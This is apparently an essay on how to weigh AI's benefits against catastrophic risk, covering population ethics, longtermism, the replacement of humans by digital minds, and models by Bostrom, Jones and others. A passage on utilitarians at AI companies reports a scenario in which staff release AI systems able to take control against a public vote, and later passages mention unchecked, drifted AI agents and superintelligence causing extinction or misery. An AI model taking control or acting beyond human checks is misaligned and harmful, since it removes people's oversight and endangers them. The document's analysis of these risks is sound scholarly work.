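$$\int_0^\infty N(t)^{\nu}\, e^{-\rho t}\, u\!\left(\left[\sum_i c_i(t)^{\mu}\right]^{1/\mu}\right) M(t)\, dt$$

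where *N* is the number of people, *c* is each person's consumption, *M* is the probability that humanity is still alive, and *ρ* (rho) is the discount rate on welfare. If *ν* (nu) is 1, doubling the population doubles the value of that moment. If *ν* is 0, population size has no direct effect. The other parameter, *μ* (mu), sets the aversion to inequality. Two people who consume 1 and 9 do as well as two who consume 5 each when *μ* is 1, since the expression in square brackets comes to 10 both times. When *μ* is 0.5 the results are 16 and 20, and as *μ* falls without limit only the poorer person counts.

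The two debates are linked because a growing population offsets discounting. With welfare discounted at 1.5 percent and population growing by 1 percent a year, the effective rate is 0.5 percent if *ν* is 1 and 1.5 percent if it is 0. A moment a century away keeps about 61 percent of its weight in the first case and 22 percent in the second. Growiec and Prettner warn that a powerful AI with *ν* at 0 might prefer a small population and bring it about through measures ranging from birth control to killing. They also expect any single setting to differ from what some people want, so even a system built to serve human welfare could produce bad outcomes for many.

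### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that, for any number of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion, so 1,100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each would be better.

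Rejecting the total view is not enough to escape this, because a short argument leads to the same place without mentioning totals.

| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 |
| B | the same people at 101, and 99 billion more at 1 |
| C | 100 billion people at 3 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, with welfare shared equally and a higher average (3 instead of 2). So C is better than A, and repeating the argument with more people and lower welfare leads to the same conclusion even when the lives in C are barely worth living. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of the two comparisons or denying that "better than" is transitive.

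In the first comparison, the average view ranks A above B, since A's average is 100 and B's is 2. But it also has the odd result that adding people in slightly milder agony to a world where everyone is in agony is an improvement, because it raises the average. Critical-level views can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by setting the level high enough, but then they sometimes rank adding a miserable person above adding contented ones. For example, with a level of 40, adding ten contented people at 30 changes the total by −100, while adding one miserable person at −50 changes it by −90.

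Philosophers spent years looking for a formula without such results. Since 2000, the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that the search must fail. One of them, published in 2011, uses five conditions, which in simplified form are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everybody in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
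- Lifting enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- A slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to nearly the same level.
- There is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of lives worth living.
- Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

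No transitive ranking of populations meets all five conditions. The total view violates the last, because enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh anything. The average and critical-level views violate the fourth.

Arrow's theorem no longer applies once we can compare different people's welfare, but Arrhenius's theorems already assume that we can, so measuring welfare better does not avoid them. Net benefit can still be a consistent criterion, since the total view ranks every pair of populations without a cycle. But Arrhenius proved that any consistent ranking has at least one consequence that most people find very hard to accept. A company that claims a net benefit over the long run has therefore accepted one of these consequences, knowingly or not.

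Some philosophers and economists now think that their colleagues have worried too much about the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, who disagree about which theory is right, argued that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. They noted that our intuitions about enormous populations may be unreliable, and that many rival theories have similar implications. The paper removes a standard reason for dismissing the total view, but it does not argue that the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

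### Does the far future outweigh everything else?

If future people count as much as we do, their welfare could outweigh ours, because there may be a great many of them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, meaning everything more than a century away.

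Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that the future will contain 10²⁴ lives. They suppose that spending a billion dollars well on AI safety would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10¹⁹ lives saved, or a trillion for every 100 dollars. Even if the future held only 10¹⁴ lives, 100 dollars would save a hundred on average, whereas the most effective global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one. They add that someone who sees no value in extra people could still care what future people's lives are like, which the goals of a powerful AI might determine for a very long time.

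The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that these figures ignore later risks. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he examined a simple model in which each century that humanity survives has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$(1-r)v + (1-r)^2v + \dots = \frac{(1-r)v}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 percent, this comes to 4*v*. Removing this century's risk entirely but leaving later risks alone would raise the value to *v/r*, or 5*v*. The gain is exactly one century's worth of value, *v*, whatever the risk is. Similarly, a person saved from drowning today gains much less if they are likely to drown next week. In this model, people who think extinction is likely in every century should not regard preventing it in this one as astronomically valuable.

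Longtermists usually answer that the danger will pass, perhaps because humanity settles other planets or because well-designed AI keeps the peace. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after the present one, removing this century's 20 percent risk gains about 21 centuries of value instead of one. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall weak, but they would have to be extremely weak for his result to hold, since even a 1 percent chance raises the gain this much.

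His other main reply is that longtermism applies to a limited range of decisions. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he argues that most choices have only a tiny probability of a large lasting effect, and that their unpredictable good and bad effects tend to cancel out. He accepts that a programme to detect dangerous asteroids may have been an exception. On this view, considering the far future would not help a company decide whether to release a better writing assistant. The far future matters only for choices that could change the chance of a catastrophe or set the course of a civilization, as some decisions about advanced AI might.

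### Who does "humanity" leave out?

An AI system that lets farmers keep chickens closer together could make meat cheaper. Aggregate net benefit to humanity includes the savings but not the harm to the chickens, although people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. The usual reason for counting a stranger's pain is that it is bad for the stranger, and that reason seems to apply to any animal that can suffer. But people may have special duties to their own species, as they do to their own families.

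Including other beings could greatly change the result. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) examine three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that all three endorse general principles that could give human interests very low priority, then play down this implication by recommending rather cautious policies.

Nobody knows whether AI systems can have welfare. Hong sets that question aside and asks what would follow if they had a great deal of it. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had described possible "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. In Hong's example, the resources that support one happy human could support ten of these minds, each with a hundred times that person's welfare.

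Replacing her with them raises total welfare from 1 to 1,000 and also raises the average. Prioritarians who add up the square roots of each individual's welfare get 10 × 10 = 100 instead of 1. Even someone who gave no weight to welfare above the human maximum would count ten lives at that maximum against one. Each replacement is therefore an improvement according to all these views, and enough of them would leave no humans. The argument fails under the strong person-affecting view, but only because the populations are incomparable under that view, so the view can't be used to show that replacing humanity would be worse.

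Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, first adds up welfare within each group and then gives extra welfare less weight the more the group already has. Suppose digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and that *x* percent of all resources go to humans and *y* percent to digital minds. With square roots as the weighting, the best division maximizes

$$\sqrt{1000\,y} + \sqrt{x}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

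which gives humans about 0.1 percent. With logarithms in place of square roots, each group gets half, however efficient the digital minds are.

Hong supports the idea with cases where people already seem to care about groups. In one, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each. A shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each but wipe out the bears. Many would choose the reserve, although the mall produces twice as much welfare.

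The theory's weak point is that its support for human survival depends on what counts as a group, which cannot be determined from the welfare of individuals. If digital minds made by ten companies were ten groups, the human share under logarithms would fall from a half to one eleventh. If every individual were a group of one, the theory would become ordinary prioritarianism and favour replacement again. Still, Hong shows that someone who cares only about welfare can consistently oppose replacing humanity, which is difficult under more familiar theories.

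Economists have begun to put the same question into their models. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add a single parameter, *λ* (lambda), to a formula for total welfare:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[U(C_Y) + \lambda\, V(X_A)\right] dt$$

The first part in brackets is the utility of human consumption. *X* is the activity of AI agents that people have not checked and that has drifted from what people wanted. If there are 100 units of AI labour, humans can verify 60 percent of it, and the agents are 75 percent aligned, then *X* is 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 units. Catalini and colleagues call *λ* = 0 the Parasite view, which treats those 10 units as pure waste. On the Successor view, where *λ* = 1, AI systems are our descendants and the 10 units are their legitimate consumption. Even the collapse of human consumption is then acceptable if *V* is large enough.

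The choice of *λ* can determine whether net benefit is positive or negative. If human utility fell by 40 while *V* rose by 50, the result would be a loss of 40 when *λ* is 0 and a gain of 10 when it is 1, breaking even at 0.8. But *λ* combines two questions, whether AI systems have any welfare and how much it should count if they do. An agent that files thousands of pointless lawsuits uses electricity but may not enjoy anything, so someone who believes in complete equality between humans and sentient machines could still regard all of that activity as waste.

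### Utilitarians at AI companies

The choice of who counts may already affect how people build AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in the AI Frontiers commentary *Suicidal Compassion* that impartial utilitarianism is common among influential staff at AI companies and endangers humanity. In its scenario, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future AI welfare might release systems able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. The commentary also notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life originating on Earth from risks to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced us, only the second kind of catastrophe would have occurred.

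The evidence about what staff believe is thin. One researcher, Andrew Critch, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 percent because AI would be fitter to survive. Much of the remaining evidence consists of friendships, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The commentary itself acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names want humans to die out. Its democratic point does not depend on these estimates because, like Ron DeSantis's complaint about Altman, it concerns who makes the decisions rather than whether they decide well.

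Utilitarians have several answers, some of which appear in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI systems may feel nothing, or may suffer, so a utilitarian can doubt that replacing humans with them would add welfare. A system with unintended goals would probably not pursue anyone's welfare, which gives utilitarians a strong reason to want AI under control first. One participant replies that such a system might maximize its own welfare very well. Another argues that people shouldn't reject impartiality just because they dislike its conclusions, since slave owners would also have disliked the conclusion that they should free their slaves.

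Under the first two answers, whether human survival is preferable to a future of AIs depends on the evidence. Suppose a human future is worth 50 units, and a future of AIs has a 20 percent chance of being worth 1,000, a 20 percent chance of being worth −1,000 and a 60 percent chance of being worth nothing. The AI future's expected value is zero, so a utilitarian prefers the human one. If the chance of 1,000 rises to 30 percent and the chance of nothing falls to 50 percent, the expected value becomes 100 and the utilitarian prefers the AI future. A utilitarian who finds this disturbing has to add some other principle, such as a right of existing people not to be displaced.

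Hendrycks would change the weights instead. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a formula for the view, mentioned earlier, that concern should follow connection. An agent *u* ranks outcomes by

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i)$$

where *w* is the welfare of each being, human, animal or artificial, and *c* is its connection to the agent. Utilitarianism is the special case in which *c* is 1 for everyone, and egoism the case in which it is 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else. Hendrycks measures connection by shared information, such as memories and character traits, and divides the credit for each piece among all who carry it. If an AI makes 1,000 identical copies of itself and then deletes 999, it loses almost nothing that it has reason to care about. Connection also fades as information passes down the generations, so distant descendants count for less without any separate discount rate.

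*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the utilitarian blog Bentham's Bulldog, objects that under this division of weight, creating a million identical copies of a person being tortured, all in the same torment, would add almost nothing to the badness, because the copies would share the original's weight. The theory also shares a fault with the average view. Since the total weight is fixed, adding people who are slightly less miserable than everyone else draws weight away from those who are worse off, and so counts as an improvement. The illustrative weights that Hendrycks supplies make a person matter to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does, which would give them more reason to avoid a stubbed toe than to prevent a famine abroad.

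## How large a risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

The choice of who counts matters most when AI might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He prefers to compare building it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because people are also at risk without it. About 170,000 people now die every day.

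### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would let medicine hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

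$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

More generally, launching at once is better than never launching if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of a year of life in each case. If life after success were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 67 percent.

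Discounting later years of life has a much larger effect. A yearly discount rate *ρ* adds *ρ* to both death rates in the formula. The table shows the effect in Bostrom's 1,400-year case.

| Yearly discount rate | Limit if life is equally good | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people already expect, because most of the extra centuries hardly count.

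### How long to wait

Never launching is not the only alternative to launching today. Safety research might lower the risk in the meantime, although people would go on dying while they waited. If research shrinks the risk at a yearly rate *s*, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best moment to launch, without discounting, is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + s}$$

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction, and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now, when the risk is 19 percent. Another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived if the launch had gone ahead, so the gain and loss roughly cancel.

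The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research cut the risk by 90 percent a year, a delay of 1.7 years would be enough. If it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting would achieve so little that launching immediately and accepting the 50 percent risk would be better.

With research at 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Making life after success twice as good then shortens it to 6.7 years, and making it ten times as good, to 4.1. Further improvements have little effect, because once life after success is good enough, the best delay depends mainly on the chance of living to see it.

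Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. He therefore favors building the system quickly and pausing just before the finished system goes into wide use, when he thinks a pause is most useful. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the pause should last between a few months and a few years.

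### What the model leaves out

Bostrom sets aside future generations, digital minds and the division of gains between countries. He also says the models don't support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push AI development into military programmes or less cooperative states.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He objects that most people do not value their lives the way the model assumes. If asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance of living to 1,000, they would probably reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Like many people, he also cares about future generations, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

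Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong. One said the calculation ignores that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another called the outlook "deeply sociopathic" and argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

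Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall position. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He said that concern for one's children favours delay, while concern for one's parents favours haste. A reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

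The reply about parents and children does not cover people who are not yet born, and even modest concern for them changes the result considerably. One commenter proposed a test in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk, this would lengthen the delay from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

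Several commenters also complained that the main calculations neglect other ways to extend life. Bostrom does model a fall in death rates before launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the best delay in the same example would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 10 percent. A person who expects such progress should therefore accept a longer delay, even if they care only about people alive today.

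In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The formula therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, chosen at random, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. A commenter who found the second option monstrous argued that the first is worse, since it would probably leave no one to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Both answers are reasonable, but in giving them he concedes that a rise in expected life-years is not enough to justify a launch.

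### Counting everyone who might ever live

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted all possible future people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each year of delay in settling other galaxies wastes energy that could have supported enormous numbers of lives, but those galaxies will last for billions of years. If the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while one percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected value by a hundredth. Lowering the risk by one point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

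The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. The 2003 paper notes that utilitarians who count only existing people have more reason to care about speed.

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) shows how much depends on what a delay endangers. Binder assumes that superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered viruses and nuclear war, and chooses the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. If *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from those other threats, the best moment to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

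$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's, with the risk to humanity in place of the individual death rate. The results below assume that research lowers the risk from AI by 10 percent a year.

| What a delay endangers | Yearly risk | Launch when the risk from AI falls to |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% |
| A country that fears nuclear attack | 1% | 9% |
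| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% |

Better safety techniques could therefore do harm, depending on who uses them. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of catastrophe from a launch from 12 percent to 5 percent. The frightened country, which would have waited without the technique, would now launch immediately, although humanity's chances would be better if it waited until the risk was 1 percent.

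### Economic growth against extinction

People may want advanced AI for the wealth it could create as well as for medical advances. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to keep using it.

The acceptable risk depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the risk of catastrophe, which is 10 here. As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and survival matters more, so the ratio rises until another year of AI is no longer worthwhile.

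How soon they should stop depends on *η*, here the rate at which extra consumption loses its value for one person.

| *η* | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the threshold falls from 10 to 5. The ratio for average Americans already exceeds 5, so they should not start at all, whichever of these values *η* has. Poorer people might still want to start. At *η* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption and would therefore gain from going ahead.

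The first row differs sharply from the others because utility is bounded above when *η* is greater than 1. At *η* = 2, Jones's formula for the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life now has a utility of 6, death has 0, and no amount of wealth can raise utility above 7.

The same utility functions can be applied to a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone or makes them permanently richer.

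| *η* | Consumption needed to justify a 10 percent risk | Highest risk that unlimited wealth could justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times today's | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 3 times today's | 14% |
| 3 | no amount is enough | 8% |

Sam Altman has called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people unacceptable. If *η* is above 2.5, no increase in wealth alone could justify that risk. At *η* = 2, a tripling of consumption would be enough to justify it.

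Longer lives could justify much larger risks than economic growth could. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars. By Bostrom's formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of up to 50 percent without discounting, even if nobody became any richer. The prospect of curing ageing is therefore a stronger argument for a dangerous launch than economic growth, which is a fairly weak one. But anyone who argues this way also has to show that ageing can be cured and that no safer technology could do it.

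### What a 1 percent risk costs

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks what it would be worth paying to make it safer. At his round figure of 10 million dollars for a statistical life, a 1 percent risk of death is worth

$$0.01 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

per person, which is more than the yearly American GDP of about 85,000 dollars a head. The figure can exceed a year's income because it covers all the years that people might lose, which for an average American number about 40.

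By the same calculation, a company that exposed every American to a 1 percent risk of death would have to bring them benefits worth an average of more than 100,000 dollars each to do more good than harm. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the average would have to be more than 1,000 dollars.

The value of a statistical life holds only for small risks. If that value is 10 million dollars, multiplying it by a 50 percent risk of death gives 5 million dollars. Most people could not pay nearly that much to remove the risk, and they would probably demand far more to accept it.

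How much to spend on AI safety depends on how likely the work is to succeed, as well as on willingness to pay. In the main version of his model, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its GDP on AI safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That spending figure counts only the people alive today, and including one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5 percent.

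For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The weakest part of the calculation is the amount of risk that each dollar of safety research removes, which Jones had to assume. The model makes a strong case for research into that amount, but a weaker case for any particular budget.

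### When the losses add up to infinity

Expected value can also fail to give a usable answer at all. Suppose a technology has a one-in-two chance of halving everyone's consumption, a one-in-four chance of cutting it to a quarter, a one-in-eight chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on without end. If utility is −1/*c*, these outcomes have utilities of −2, −4, −8 and so on. The expected utility is

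$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac14(-4)+\tfrac18(-8)+\dots = -1-1-1-\dots$$

which is minus infinity. No finite benefit could make up for it. If each outcome were only a third as likely as the one before, the sum would be finite.

In 2009, Martin Weitzman proved a general result of this kind, the "dismal theorem", with climate change in mind. A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when we have little experience of a danger, because we are unsure how widely the outcomes could vary. If utility also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should be willing to give up almost everything today for a little more security in the worst case.

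William Nordhaus replied that both conditions are necessary and that the second is doubtful, because people do not behave as if extinction were infinitely bad. They accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy a newspaper, and governments spend only modest sums on detecting asteroids. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the sum is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Weitzman accepted that a limit would make the sum finite, but pointed out that the result could then depend heavily on where the analyst sets it.

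Jones's models avoid the problem by giving death a utility of zero, so that each person loses six units a year through extinction rather than an infinite number. This is reasonable if extinction is the worst that AI could do. Some LessWrong readers objected that AI could do worse, since a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people in control of one, might keep others alive in misery. If failure were as bad as a successful 1,400-year life is good, Bostrom's limit would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. If it were ten times as bad, the limit would be 9 percent.

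### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Unlimited gains cause a similar problem. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, above the certainty of a modest one. Ordinary expected value theory is fanatical when there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future is worth 10¹⁵ lives, more than a hundred thousand times the number of people alive today.

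Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of trades like this. You are certain to live one more happy year, and someone offers you a 99.9 percent chance of ten years instead, which seems a good exchange. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. If you accept 10,000 offers, you have about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die today.

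Beckstead and Thomas conclude that everyone has to accept one of three unattractive positions. The first is recklessness, which means taking all the trades. The second is timidity, which means refusing one of them and so holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive.

Hayden Wilkinson defends the first position in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on things they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient civilisations. If total value has a ceiling, for example, a further gain is worth less the more good the past already contains, which seems an odd reason to change a policy on AI.

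The fanaticism objection applies to arguments that start from a minute probability and reach a large expected value only because the future could be so large. A developer can argue this way by claiming a minute chance of securing that future, and a critic by claiming a minute chance of losing it. But worrying about AI is not necessarily fanatical. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, far more than one in a billion.

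The timid position, that utility is bounded, removes fanaticism and the dismal theorem if the bound applies to both gains and losses. Bounded utility is also why Jones's models are cautious about trading survival for wealth when *η* is 2 or more. Bostrom's 97 percent limit does not require infinite values, but it does assume that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. If no life, however long, could be worth more than twice what people already expect, the limit would be below 50 percent.

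The conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* still holds if there is a limit to how much value the future can have. If the future is already so good that more of it adds little, a delay would lose even less value than Bostrom supposed, while extinction would still lose nearly all of it. Jones's estimate of a 100,000-dollar loss also holds, because it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks rather than on how good life could become.

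### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Someone may refuse a gamble with humanity's survival because they dislike the possibility of ending up with nothing, even if they don't think that long lives or great wealth have diminishing value. Expected value doesn't account for this aversion, because it weights each outcome by its probability alone.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed an alternative in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two outcomes, she starts from the worse one and adds a fraction of the possible improvement:

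$$V = u_{\text{worst}} + f(p)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}})$$

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *f* reflects the person's attitude to risk. If *f(p)* = *p*, the formula gives expected utility. A cautious person might use *f(p)* = *p*², which gives a 50 percent chance of success a weight of only 25 percent. The table applies that rule to three earlier cases.

| What success brings | Limit by expected value | Limit with *f(p)* = *p*² |
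|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 83% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 18% |
| Unlimited wealth, *η* = 2 | 14% | 7% |

Caution of this kind lowers the limits considerably but does not reverse Bostrom's result when the prize is 35 times what people already have.

Buchak's theory gives up one of the axioms Harsanyi used to derive the weighted sum. Critics say it can also lead people to turn down free information before they decide. She answers that rational people can differ in how much weight they give the worst case relative to the best, just as they differ in what they want. She also argues that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. A company that launches a superintelligence is choosing for eight billion people, so on this view its own attitude to risk is irrelevant.

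However, Richard Pettigrew has pointed out that a risk-averse person who counts all future people might prefer extinction to survival. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 30 percent chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The expected value of carrying on is 40, but with the risk-averse weighting *f(p)* = *p*², its value is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, which is worse than extinction. Pettigrew presents this as a problem for risk-averse decision theories, not as a recommendation. Giving extra weight to the worst case therefore protects humanity from a reckless launch only if extinction is close to the worst possible outcome.

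## Can anyone estimate whether the total is positive?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only to someone who knows roughly how likely a catastrophe is and how large the benefits would be. Economists have begun to measure the benefits AI already brings. The worst harms have not happened, so the evidence about them is mostly people's expectations.

### What people would need to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated from the share who refused each amount that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people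 get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The median user would need about $11. The average is eleven times higher because a minority would demand much more. About 12 percent refused even $500, and the calculation counts them as if $500 were enough. If they had needed $1,000, the average would rise by about $60 and the yearly total would rise to about $255 billion.

People may also demand money to give up a product mainly because everyone else still has it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this with social media in a 2023 experiment. College students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student who uses a chatbot only to keep up with her classmates might answer the same way, and the $172 billion would include her as someone who benefits.

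Dependence causes a similar error. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that surveys of this kind take people's preferences as given, even if a product has manipulated those preferences. Someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot would demand more to give it up, which would raise the estimated benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out companies' profits, addiction, lost expertise and any effect on scientific discovery.

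If a statistical life is valued at Jones's round figure of $10 million, $172 billion a year is worth as much as preventing about 17,000 deaths a year. An added 1-in-20,000 annual risk of death for every American would cancel out that benefit. The benefit is therefore large compared with the deaths that families have so far blamed on chatbots, but even a small chance of a catastrophe could outweigh it.

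### What output figures miss

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces, misses most of this surplus because a free answer has no price. If a man uses a free chatbot to prepare an equally good tax return instead of paying an accountant 200 dollars, GDP falls by 200 dollars unless he spends the money on something else.

GDP also misses many harms. If criminals use cloned voices to steal people's savings, the theft itself does not lower GDP, and the software that families buy to screen their calls raises it. Spending on AI counts as output too, before anyone knows whether it will pay off. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) finds that AI already affects American GDP through a boom in investment.

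Even at work, some of AI's benefits don't increase output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. But workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saving as leisure on the job, which is good for them but does not show up in GDP.

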